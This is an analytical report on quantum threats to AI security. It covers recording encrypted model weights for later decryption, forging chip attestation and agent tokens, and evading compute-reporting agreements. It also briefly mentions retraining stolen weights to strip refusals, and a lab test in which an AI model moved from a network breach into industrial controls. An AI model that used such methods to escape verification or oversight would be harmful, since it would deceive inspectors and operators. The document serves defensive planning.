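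A practical break of a widely used cipher would be much harder to handle. Publishing it would help attackers, but keeping it secret would leave everyone else using a cipher that a few companies and governments knew was broken. In July, Anthropic raised the question of how to handle such a break and said that the answer would need input from academics, governments and industry. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could steal an unpublished attack, so secrecy would also make the laboratory a target. Attackers might not need to steal it, because The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the three US agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get AI models with similar abilities.

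## Stealing model weights by recording encrypted traffic

Switching to a new cipher does not protect traffic that someone has already recorded. The Cloud Security Alliance and several companies that sell post-quantum products assert that adversaries are already recording encrypted model weights to decrypt years later with a quantum computer. The attack could work, but weights lose their value so quickly that a recording made in 2026 would probably be worthless before a quantum computer could decrypt it. Users' conversations with AI systems stay sensitive for much longer and are the more worrying target.

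### What the attacker needs

The attack works only if the weights cross a network that the attacker can tap. This is plausible because developers send copies of a finished model to every data centre that serves it, and each transfer gives an eavesdropper another chance. Using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the Washington Post reported in 2013 that US and British intelligence agencies had tapped the private cables between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's.

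Storing the weights is cheap, because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one hard drive. Recognising the right 2 terabytes is harder, because a busy link of 100 gigabits per second carries that much in under three minutes. Recording everything on that link for a year would take nearly 400 petabytes. An attacker could instead watch for a very large transfer from a known training site shortly before a product launch. Lider's *Kripto novčanici pod prijetnjom kvantnih napada* reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, also expects attackers to focus on valuable, long-lived data because of the cost of storage and processing.

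The recording must include the first few kilobytes of the connection, in which the two computers exchange public keys, because Shor's algorithm uses these to compute the private keys. Gaps later in the recording matter much less. The usual ciphers encrypt traffic in separate pieces of up to 16 kilobytes, so an attacker who misses one piece loses about 8,000 weights out of a trillion. A recording of another transfer of the same model could supply the missing weights.

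The connection must also have relied on RSA or elliptic curves alone. If the two computers used a hybrid with ML-KEM, the attacker would have to break ML-KEM as well. Finally, the quantum computer has to arrive while the weights are still valuable, which is the hardest condition to meet.

### One key for each session

Older web connections often relied on one long-term RSA key. A visitor's browser chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it, so anyone who later obtained the server's private key could decrypt years of recorded traffic. Most modern connections have forward secrecy, in which the two computers create fresh keys for each session and delete them afterwards, so a thief who later breaks into the server cannot find the keys to earlier sessions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Europol recommends forward secrecy and version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that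 secures web connections, as defences against harvesting.

Deleting the keys does not stop a quantum attacker. The public keys crossed the network, so the recording contains them, and Shor's algorithm can calculate a private key from a public one. Forward secrecy only means that the attacker has to repeat the calculation for every session.

How much this helps depends on the machine. Suppose an operator splits a model across 1,000 connections to send it faster, each with its own elliptic-curve keys. A superconducting machine like the one in Google's estimate, at about 12 minutes per key, would take a little over eight days to decrypt them all. The 11,961-atom design, at 264 days per key, would take more than 700 years. But if the whole model travelled over one connection, either machine would need to break only one key.

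Conversations are different because there are so many that an attacker would have to choose whose to open. A machine that breaks a key every 12 minutes would break about 44,000 in a year, and a popular chatbot handles far more sessions than that in a day. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare expects attackers to look for efficiency while early machines are scarce and expensive, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline as researchers narrow the path* (2026). The first machines might therefore be used against a minister or a dissident, but most users would be safe from them.

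### Weights on a disk

A stolen drive encrypted with AES-256 is a different case, because that cipher resists a quantum computer. If the developer keeps the key in separate hardware, the thief could hold the drive for twenty years and still be unable to read it.

The one exception is a common design in which storage software encrypts a file with AES, encrypts the AES key with a public key, and stores the two results together. If the public key is an RSA key, a thief who copies both could recover the AES key by running Shor's algorithm on a large enough quantum computer, then decrypt the file.

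Developers can also use AES to protect transfers. A company that controls both data centres can carry an AES key from one to the other in a hardware device, then encrypt the weights with it before sending them. An attacker who later broke the connection's own encryption would still face another layer of AES. Delivering keys this way is impractical for a service with millions of users. In his memo *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2026) tells federal agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys. He gives no reason, but the main difficulty is probably delivering and replacing the keys. That effort seems reasonable for a handful of data centres and one very valuable file.

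### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether an organisation has started its migration early enough. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the organisation needs to replace its cryptography, and z the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret. The last message under the old cryptography goes out y years from now, and it has to stay secret for another x years.

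Once someone has recorded the data, y no longer matters for that recording, and the question is whether x is greater than z. The following table applies this to traffic recorded in December 2026, assuming that weights are useful for two years, training methods for five and users' conversations for twenty. It covers two possible arrival dates for the machine, December 2029 and December 2036. The first date is very early, though the technology chief of IBM Quantum Safe has said that attacks could come that year, according to Help Net Security.

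| Recorded in December 2026 | Useful until | Machine in December 2029 (z = 3) | Machine in December 2036 (z = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (x = 2) | December 2028 | Machine is a year too late | Machine is eight years too late |
| Training methods (x = 5) | December 2031 | Exposed for two years | Machine is five years too late |
| User conversations (x = 20) | December 2046 | Exposed for 17 years | Exposed for ten years |

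For traffic that a company has yet to send, y matters again. A company that finishes its migration in December 2030 has a y of four years. For weights, x + y is then six, which is more than three but less than ten, so the company is too slow for the early machine and fast enough for the later one. Subtracting the useful life from the arrival date gives the last safe date for the switch:

| Data to protect | Machine in December 2029 | Machine in December 2036 |
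|---|---|---|
| Model weights | December 2027 | December 2034 |
| Training methods | December 2024 | December 2031 |
| User conversations | December 2009 | December 2016 |

Both dates for conversations passed before chatbots like today's existed, but a company that switches now still protects every later conversation.

The inequality crudely treats data as fully valuable until a certain day and worthless afterwards. It also assumes that everything becomes readable as soon as the machine arrives, but with the 264-day design, an attacker who switched the machine on in December 2029 would not decrypt the first recording until about September 2030.

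But z could be much shorter if someone broke the old methods without a quantum computer. Rumours that AI had already broken RSA were still circulating in early December 2026, when Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that companies including his had received a briefing on something serious. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that he told people to assume that anything based on RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Xataka's *“Hay cosas peores” que romper RSA-2048* reports that, when asked whether RSA-2048 was broken, he replied that there are worse things. Neither he nor the US agencies claimed that it was broken.

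Kobeissi, the cryptographer who had criticised Anthropic's disclosure, called the claim about 256-bit curves a hypothesis. That seems right, since nobody has published evidence for it. Prince's remarks make it somewhat more likely that the undisclosed discoveries affect common methods. If an ordinary computer could soon break these keys, attackers could read recordings of current weights while the models were still new, which would make harvesting a serious threat.

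### How long weights stay useful

Two years is a generous estimate of how long model weights stay valuable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. At that rate, a government that recorded the encrypted weights of a leading model in December 2026 could download a comparable open model around April 2027. The recorded model would still be ahead of open models in December 2029 only if the gap were three years, nine times as long.

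The gap could widen if the companies that release the best open models stopped doing so, or if governments forbade it. It may also be larger for some skills than for others. But even a two-year gap would close before 2029, if a quantum computer that could decrypt the traffic arrived then.

Old weights can still be useful for some purposes after a better free model exists. A developer might train a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws or designing pathogens, and never release it. Open models might match its general ability within months but still lack the dangerous skill if their developers had removed the relevant material from the training data. Someone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Such a model's weights might stay useful for five or ten years.

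Weights also reveal part of the model's design, such as its size and internal layout. They do not include the training code or the record of failed experiments, which a rival might value more. To get these, an attacker has to capture other traffic, such as code that researchers copy between sites. The table's figure of five years for training methods is a guess, and it may be too long because competitors often rediscover one another's ideas.

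Another case is a model that stays in service for a long time. If an army builds a 2026 model into equipment and still uses that model in 2036, an enemy with the weights could search in private for inputs that make it fail, then use them against the equipment. Here x is the equipment's service life.

The strongest reason to worry about old weights is memorised data. Language models can reproduce some passages from their training text word for word, and an attacker with the weights can try as many prompts as they like without anyone noticing. If the developer trained the model on private conversations or medical records, an attacker could extract some of these in 2036, and they could still do harm. Such weights need protection for as long as the most sensitive data in them does, perhaps twenty years. An attacker would probably recover only a small fraction of the data, and would not know in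 advance which fraction. A developer can avoid most of this risk by leaving private data out of the training set.

### Whether anyone is recording weights

There appears to be no documented case of anyone harvesting a developer's encrypted weights. The public evidence for the Cloud Security Alliance's assertion consists of general warnings about encrypted data, some of which describe harvesting as already happening and others only as a risk.

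The NSA makes the firmest claim. Its December release said that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information", CBS News reports, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* describes a similar earlier warning. Neither article gives an example. The White House's June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describe such collection only as a risk. An October report by Europol and University Carlos III of Madrid found no clear evidence that anyone is exploiting the technique systematically and on a large scale, according to WAM's *Europol warns of quantum computing threats to cryptocurrencies, sensitive data* (2026).

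In June 2013 the Guardian published NSA procedures, also leaked by Snowden, that let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. The procedures do not mention quantum computers.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because copying the light in a fibre leaves the sender's files untouched and the victim may never find out. The NSA may also know of cases it cannot publish, though it has a reason to stress the danger because it wants organisations to upgrade. Large intelligence agencies probably store some encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. It is unknown whether that traffic includes any model weights, and the companies that say it does sell products to protect against this kind of theft.

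### Easier ways to steal a model

Someone who breaks into a machine running the model, or an employee with access, can take the decrypted weights the same day, while they are still ahead of every open model. Post-quantum cryptography prevents neither kind of theft. Goldberg asked why attackers would bother with a quantum computer while companies still have unpatched flaws and employees who click on malicious links.

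RAND and Irregular list 38 ways to steal model weights, many of which work today. Decrypting recorded traffic with a quantum computer would add one more. Training methods stay useful for longer than weights, so they should be a better target for this kind of attack, but a rival can often learn them by hiring someone who knows them or, as RAND warned, through a conversation.

Recording traffic requires no accomplice or break-in, and the victim is unlikely to notice. An agency that already taps the right cable can keep a suspicious 2-terabyte transfer for the price of a hard drive. At that price, even a very small chance of learning something useful may justify keeping it. Agencies may therefore record such transfers even if doing so is a poor way to steal a model.

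This suggests that a developer should spend most of its security budget on access controls, staff vetting and protecting the machines that run the model. Post-quantum key establishment is still worth having for transfers of the weights, because it costs little by comparison and adding it later would not protect traffic that has already been recorded.

### How much traffic is already protected

The best public figures on the use of post-quantum encryption come from Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors. It began to support hybrid key establishment for websites in 2022, and in 2023 it extended this protection to its connections with the servers behind those sites and to many of its internal links. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that more than half of the traffic started by people used post-quantum encryption in the last week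 of October 2025. By December 2026 the share was 73 per cent.

The share rose quickly because a few browser makers and large networks could enable the new key exchange for all their users. A browser opens the connection by offering both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-KEM key. If the server supports only the older elliptic-curve method, the browser usually falls back to it, and the session can still be recorded now and decrypted later.

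The 73 per cent figure covers only connections between people's browsers and Cloudflare. Cloudflare may then forward a prompt to a server that still uses the old method, as most of the servers behind its sites do. Much AI traffic comes from programs rather than people, and the figure excludes it. It also excludes transfers of weights between a developer's own data centres.

AI developers and cloud providers have given less detail about those transfers. In December, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others said in a joint statement that they were working to help organisations and governments make the change across the internet. They did not say in it whether the links that carry their own weights use ML-KEM, and outsiders cannot measure a private link the way Cloudflare measures web traffic. A developer that owns both ends of a link can switch on its own, but one that rents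 its computers from a cloud provider may depend on what the provider supports.

### Government deadlines

Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 sets the US deadlines of 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures. They apply to federal systems that agencies have classed as especially valuable or high impact. Putting key establishment first makes sense against harvesting, since an attacker gains nothing by recording signatures in advance.

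The order does not bind AI developers directly, but it calls for a proposed rule that would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The proposed rule is due by 19 December 2026, 180 days after the order. A company that sells AI services to the government might have to comply, depending on how the final rule defines a covered contractor.

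Vought set out the rest of the schedule in a memo two days after the order. Agencies make inventories and plans until 2027, run trials until 2028, then move their priority systems to quantum-resistant algorithms. Everything else should follow by 2035, as far as risk and the available products allow. Separate rules apply to national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. New commercial products for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that cannot support them must be phased out by 2030.

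Other governments have chosen similar dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The centre's intermediate date for the most important systems is 2031. The EU's NIS Cooperation Group, where member states coordinate on cybersecurity, urges governments to adopt a strategy by the end of 2026, according to CoinGape's *Europol Warns Crypto Industry Need to “Begin Preparing Now” for Quantum Threats*. The group's roadmap gives 2030 for high-risk uses and 2035 for medium-risk ones.

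| Authority | Who should act | First date | Priority systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US White House and budget office | Civilian federal agencies | Plans by October 2026 | 2030 for key establishment, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| US national security systems policy | Operators of those systems | 2027 for new commercial products | Older systems out by 2030 | |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Large organisations | Plans by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
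| EU NIS Cooperation Group | Member states | Strategies by end of 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |

A developer that used the US date of December 2030 for its weights would be three years late if the machine arrived in December 2029, and four years early if it arrived in December 2036. The date is too late for conversations in both cases, so a service that handles them has no good reason to wait for it.

Many US agencies are far from ready to switch to post-quantum cryptography. On 6 October 2026 the GAO published an audit of 24 of the largest, which MeriTalk's *GAO* summarises. Only one had a complete, prioritised inventory of its vulnerable cryptography. None had fully estimated the cost of switching or tested post-quantum cryptography on its own systems. Eighteen said they lacked expertise in cryptography, and none of these had a plan to acquire it. Officials at 15 agencies said it was too early to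 use automated tools for the inventory, or that they were waiting for the cybersecurity agency CISA to recommend some.

Most of the inventories were missing some of the agency's most valuable or high-impact systems, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. Most also left out some systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2035, the ones most exposed to harvesting. The government estimates that moving priority systems to the new algorithms would cost about $7.1 billion, much of it to replace old equipment that cannot run them.

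The audit covers February 2024 to September 2025, as FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports, so it cannot show what the June 2026 order has achieved. The GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agreed, two agreed in part, and seven took no position. One rejected three of its four recommendations, and the Interior Department did not reply. The GAO left the agencies' letters out of the public version because they were sensitive, according to The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026).

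Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of AI developers. Their task should be easier in some ways, because they can start with the few links that carry their weights and the servers that receive their users' prompts. One federal department, by contrast, told the GAO that its unclassified systems support more than 4 million devices.

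## Forged signatures on chips, models and software agents

A signature only has to be secure when somebody checks it, so a forger gains nothing by preparing before a code-breaking quantum computer exists. For most software, this makes replacing signatures less urgent than replacing encryption. Chips are the exception, because some contain keys that nobody can change after manufacture, and a chip sold in 2026 may still be in use when such a computer is built.

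Once a quantum computer can break the keys in use, forging signatures will take less quantum computing than eavesdropping, because an eavesdropper has to break a new key for each session, while a forger has to break only one signing key. The forger can then sign any number of files on an ordinary laptop. No mathematical test can distinguish these signatures from genuine ones, because both are made with the same key.

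Some signatures also serve as evidence for years. A forger in 2036 could write a contract, date it 2026 and sign it with a key from that year. One defence is to publish the genuine file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, while the signature is still trustworthy. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, even with a quantum computer, so the backdated contract's hash would be missing from the public record.

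### The chain of trust in an AI chip

The H100 is an NVIDIA processor widely used to train and run AI models. NVIDIA publishes few details of the chip's security features, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs them from patents, talks, open driver code and experiments.

The chain begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a secret elliptic-curve key into fuses on the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues) calls this key "unique and immutable". The chip supplies the matching public key to anyone who asks for its certificate, and Shor's algorithm needs only that public key to compute the secret key.

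When NVIDIA's H100 starts up, the driver sends it firmware with a hash, a public key and a signature. A small processor on the chip checks these before it lets the firmware run. The H100 came out in 2022, two years before NIST finished its post-quantum standards, so the signature almost certainly uses RSA or an elliptic curve. NVIDIA has also used AES to authenticate start-up firmware since its Volta chips, so a forged signature alone may not be enough. A driver update can replace most of the firmware, but not the code that makes the first check, because that code is in read-only memory.

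The chip then has to prove to the customer's software which firmware and settings it is using. It hashes them, puts up to 64 of the hashes in an attestation report, and signs the report with an attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and three more certificates link the fused key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The customer's software uses its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker may have tampered with the driver that supplies the others. It checks every signature in the chain and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the hashes with those in reference files, which NVIDIA also signs.

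A forger's gain depends on which key they have. A forger with the fused key of one H100 could write a program that produces the same responses as that chip, and an AI company might send the program the key to its model weights. A forger with the key behind NVIDIA's root certificate could forge certificates for any number of nonexistent chips. The firmware-signing key would let altered firmware run on genuine chips, but the firmware's hash would not match the reference file, so the attestation should still fail unless the forger also signed a false reference file.

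NVIDIA could revoke a root certificate that somebody had broken, but every genuine chip under it would then fail the check as well.

Newer hardware is more flexible in some respects. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the BlueField-3, a processor that handles data-centre networking, keeps its factory certificate in write-protected memory but creates new run-time certificates each time it starts. It also has slots for customers' own certificate chains. A post-quantum certificate in one of those slots would help only if the chip could compute the matching signatures. NVIDIA does not support anyone else's attestation certificates for the separate security chips in some of its systems (NVIDIA, 2026).

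Converge Digest reports that the BlueField-4 attests through version 1.1 of SPDM, an industry protocol. That version supports only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, though version 1.4 added post-quantum ones in 2025.

Customers are relying more on these checks. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat presents this as a way to verify a cloud provider cryptographically instead of trusting its contract.

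### A chip with six years of service

Suppose a company installs an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) in December 2026 and runs it for six years. Its elliptic-curve root key cannot be changed. The chip would be exposed for its last three years of service if a code-breaking machine arrived in December 2029, but it would already have been out of service for four years if the machine arrived in December 2036.

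The machine's speed also affects how long an attacker would have to forge signatures. A machine that breaks a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 12 minutes could be used for forgery on the day it arrived. The 264-day atomic design would recover its first key of that length around September 2030, a little over two years before the company retired the chip. A 384-bit key would require more qubits and take about 3.4 times as long, because the number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the key length. The slower machine would then recover its first key in mid-2032, about six months before the chip was retired.

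Manufacturers will keep selling chips with old keys for some time, and later chips are more exposed:

| Chip made | Chip retired | Machine in December 2029 | Machine in December 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | December 2032 | Exposed for three years | Retired four years earlier |
| December 2028 | December 2034 | Exposed for five years | Retired two years earlier |
| December 2031 | December 2037 | Exposed for all six years | Exposed for one year |

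To be safe against the later machine, a manufacturer would have to stop using elliptic-curve root keys by December 2030. For the earlier machine, the deadline was December 2023.

The company in the example could retire its 2026 chip when the early machine arrived, losing half the chip's working life. It could also keep the chip for work in which nobody relies on its attestation, such as jobs inside the company's own locked building. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they cannot upgrade. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an NSA warning from the same month that buying devices without post-quantum firmware signatures and root keys could lead to "costly hardware replacement". AI companies have an advantage over power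 stations, for example, because they replace their main equipment every few years anyway.

### Model files, media and updates

One team often trains a model and another runs it, so whoever downloads the weights needs to know that nobody has swapped them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. The tool hashes the model's files and signs the result. Developers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or through Sigstore, a public signing service for software.

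Sigstore relies on signatures that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. Most of its software hard-codes a 256-bit elliptic-curve method, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). The firm worked with Sigstore's developers for two years to make the method configurable, and also implemented ML-DSA and LMS, a hash-based signature scheme. Sigstore (2025) has added ML-DSA to its specification for experimental use.

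A forger might gain little from breaking one developer's Sigstore key, because Sigstore normally issues a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes and records the signature in a public log. The better targets are the long-lived keys used by the service that issues the certificates and by the log. The operators can replace these keys without changing anyone's hardware, and a model's owner can sign the same weights again in minutes.

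Photographs are harder to fix afterwards. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) is a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from. A camera or an image generator signs a statement about the file, so anyone can detect later tampering. Earlier versions of the standard accepted only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. A forger who used a quantum computer to recover a camera's key could attach a valid signature to an AI-generated picture and backdate it. A news archive can protect its genuine pictures by signing them again or publishing their hashes, but it has to do so before such a computer exists.

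Most software updates also carry RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A software maker can switch to quantum-resistant signatures by sending one last update, signed with the old method, that contains the new public key. That update must also arrive before a quantum computer can break the old signatures, because after that a forger could send a similar update.

### Software agents

An AI agent that changes settings on a company's servers has to show which agent it is and whom it works for. It typically does this with a certificate or with a token, which is a short signed message attached to each request. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* cites a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attacker who could forge certificates could impersonate trusted services.

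Attackers have already forged signatures without a quantum computer. In 2023, Chinese hackers who had obtained a Microsoft signing key forged login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. The tokens passed every check. The State Department noticed the intrusion because its logs showed unusual mailbox access.

Certificates and tokens are software, so companies can replace their signature methods, but the standards are unfinished. An IETF (2026) draft for tokens combines ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature. A W3C draft for digital credentials is labelled experimental and unsuitable for production use.

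| Link in the chain | Usual method in 2026 | Quantum-vulnerable? | Replaceable after manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key fused into the chip | Elliptic curve | Yes | No |
| Signed firmware | Almost certainly RSA or elliptic curve | Yes | The firmware mostly, the first check no |
| Attestation report | Elliptic curve | Yes | Only if the chip can compute another kind of signature |
| Certificate chain | Elliptic curve for the device | Yes | The maker's certificates yes, the device's own usually no |
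| Signed model file | Elliptic curve if signed through Sigstore | Yes | Yes |
| Signed software update | RSA or elliptic curve | Yes | Yes, unless hardware does the checking |
| Agent's certificate or token | RSA or elliptic curve | Yes | Yes |

### "Trust Now, Forge Later"

On 1 October 2026 the NSA warned of a threat called "Trust Now, Forge Later", according to Eurasia Review's *The Next Surprise Attack May Arrive With A Valid Signature*. ExecutiveGov quotes the phrase as "trust now, exploit later". *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)?* traces the idea to 2018, when its author called it "Sign Today, Forge Tomorrow".

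An article in Eurasia Review illustrates the warning with what it calls a planning scenario, not a forecast. During an international crisis, a port's logistics system accepts a software update with a valid signature, and an air-defence network receives conflicting reports that all pass authentication. Commanders in several allied capitals have to decide which instructions are real, while the attacker uses AI to exploit the confusion faster than people can react.

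| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A quantum computer recovers a signing key | Known algorithm, with the size and running time calculated for machines that do not exist |
| A false update signed with that key passes the check | Follows from how signatures work |
| AI moves from the edge of a network to industrial equipment | Laboratory test on ordinary computers |
| The port and the air-defence network still accept old signatures | Assumed |
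| The attacker can deliver the update, and no other safeguard stops it | Assumed |
| Allied commanders cannot tell which instructions are genuine | Imagined |

In one run of the consultancy Booz Allen's laboratory test, an AI model went from a breach at the network's edge to actions inside an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. However, people approved every exploit, and some protections worked. For example, a motor that engineers had set to local control would not start remotely.

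The story is most likely to fail at the steps it assumes. A port that had already switched its update signatures would reject the false one, and even an unprepared port might test updates on a spare machine first. The article's best advice is to separate authentication from authority. A valid signature would get an instruction considered, but a control outside any AI model would decide whether the sender may give it. This would also help against a stolen key or an agent that misuses its own credentials, so it is worth doing no matter when the quantum computer arrives.

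### What the replacements cost

Hash-based signatures are the more conservative replacement. To sign a yes-or-no answer, a signer picks two random secrets in advance and publishes the hash of each. The signer later reveals the first secret for yes or the second for no, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. To change the answer, a forger would have to recover the other secret from its hash, and Shor's algorithm does not help with that.

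A file's 256-bit hash is equivalent to 256 such answers. Signing it this way reveals 256 secrets of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. The signer can't safely use the same set of secrets again, because a second signature would reveal some of the others and let a forger combine secrets from both signatures.

LMS shortens these signatures and combines many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer must record which keys have been used, and restoring an old backup could lead it to reuse one, which could allow forgery. A firmware maker with a few releases a year can manage this. SLH-DSA does not need this record because it chooses from so many keys that a harmful repeat is extremely unlikely, but its signatures are larger. ML-DSA, the lattice method, has smaller signatures than SLH-DSA but much larger public keys.

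| Method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, 256-bit | 64 | 64 |
| LMS, up to 1,024 signatures | 56 | 1,452 |
| ML-DSA-44, smallest version | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87, largest version | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s, compact version | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f, faster signing | 32 | 17,088 |

An attestation like the H100's, which has five certificates and one signed report, would contain 704 bytes of keys and signatures if it used a 256-bit curve, and about 41 kilobytes if it used ML-DSA-87, which the NSA requires for national security systems. A data-centre network carries 41 kilobytes in well under a millisecond. Any of these signatures is negligible in size compared with a terabyte of model weights.

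Signature size matters more for tokens, because an agent sends one in a header with every request. Many web servers reject header lines longer than about 8,000 characters by default. Encoded as text, an ML-DSA-87 signature takes about 6,200 characters and a compact SLH-DSA signature about 10,500.

ML-DSA signs in a fraction of a millisecond on a server. The compact version of SLH-DSA needs roughly two million hash calculations to sign, but only about two thousand to verify a signature. At ten million hashes a second, signing takes a fifth of a second, which is negligible for a firmware release but a burden for a small security processor that must sign many attestation reports.

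Because of these differences, hash-based signatures seem better suited to the firmware check in a chip's read-only memory, and ML-DSA to signatures that a device makes often. The firmware check has to last as long as the chip, so it should depend as little as possible on mathematics that somebody might break. A chip could also require two signatures. *Composite Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Algorithm (ML-DSA) for use in Cryptographic Message Syntax* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that combines ML-DSA with RSA or elliptic curves, though it was still a draft in May.

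### Chips that report on their owners

Two states or rival companies might one day agree to limit how much computation they use to train AI. Each could let its chips send the other signed reports of their activity. Today's attestation does not provide such reports. NVIDIA offers it as proof that a chip is genuine and runs authentic firmware. A reporting scheme would add a record of what the chip has computed and sign it in much the same way.

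A forged report would remove the evidence the agreement depends on. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden training run. It disconnects those 20,000 from the reporting system and has a program send signed reports showing them idle. The state has to break only one of the manufacturer's keys if inspectors trust any chip with a certificate from the manufacturer, but it has to break 20,000 keys if they keep a list of every chip's public key. Breaking 20,000 keys would take about 167 days on the machine that needs 12 minutes per key, and more than 14,000 years on the one that needs 264 days. A list would therefore be a strong defence against early, slow machines.

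A state caught by a genuine report could also claim that a rival had forged it, and inspectors could not settle the dispute from the signature. The claim could work even if nobody owned a quantum computer, as long as other governments believed that somebody might. Old reports would lose their value in the same way, unless inspectors had published each report's hash when it arrived.

No such agreement exists yet, so its designers can largely avoid this problem by requiring post-quantum signatures from the start. The replacement methods are available and add only a few kilobytes to each report. The remaining difficulty is the chips that companies install before an agreement is made. If the world's AI computing capacity tripled every year and manufacturers stopped using elliptic-curve keys at the end of 2027, chips with those keys would provide at most 4 per cent of the total by the end of 2030.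 If manufacturers kept using them until the end of 2029, the share could be as high as a third. The negotiators would then have to exclude those chips, monitor them in some other way or wait for their owners to retire them.

An owner who wants to cheat may also have easier options than a quantum computer. The H100's designers assumed that nobody would open the chip package and probe the connections inside, which is reasonable for a cloud customer but not for a government that owns thousands of chips and can afford to destroy some. In October 2025 university researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Post-quantum signatures would not have stopped it, because the attackers copied the secret key instead of calculating it.

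## Whether quantum computers could train or run AI models better

A quantum computer that breaks cryptography would not necessarily be of any use for AI. Studies that expect a sudden rise in AI capability also need the machine to speed up machine learning. Sevilla and Moreno describe this possibility as "compute overhang", in which methods that people already know but find too slow suddenly become practical. No published algorithm appears to offer this for a large model once someone counts the cost of loading the data, reading out the result and correcting errors. The main candidates are these:

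| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-type search | A set of options and a test for the right one | One option that passes | Quadratic, proved |
| Quantum linear algebra (HHL) | A system of linear equations | A quantum state that encodes the solution | Exponential over known general methods, under strict conditions |
| Trained quantum circuits | Data and adjustable gate settings | Predictions | None proved in general |
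| Decoded quantum interferometry | A list of constraints | An answer that satisfies many of them | Apparently exponential for one algebraic problem |

These speedups count steps and ignore how long each step takes.

### Training as a search

Some legal compute thresholds are set at 10²⁶ training operations. If a run of that size were purely a search, with each operation testing one option, Grover's algorithm would need about 10¹³ sequential steps. This assumption is very generous to quantum computers. Google's estimate for breaking elliptic curves implies about 150,000 Toffoli gates a second, so at one gate per step the search would take about two years. Running all 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about three months.

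A real test would take far more than one gate. If each test takes a million operations, the same run covers only 10²⁰ options, and Grover's algorithm needs 10¹⁰ rounds. But each round repeats the million operations, so the search needs 10¹⁶ operations and takes about 2,000 years instead of two. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) adds that many operations that take an ordinary processor one clock cycle would require thousands of Toffoli gates. At a thousand gates per operation, the search would take two million years.

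Grover's algorithm is useful only for searches with no guidance about where to look, whereas ordinary training is guided by the gradient. The gradient shows, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the model's errors larger or smaller. Training moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, then repeats the process. This makes it possible to train models with billions of weights. Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps to find the best settings for even a tiny model with 1,000 weights, each either 0 or 1, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings.

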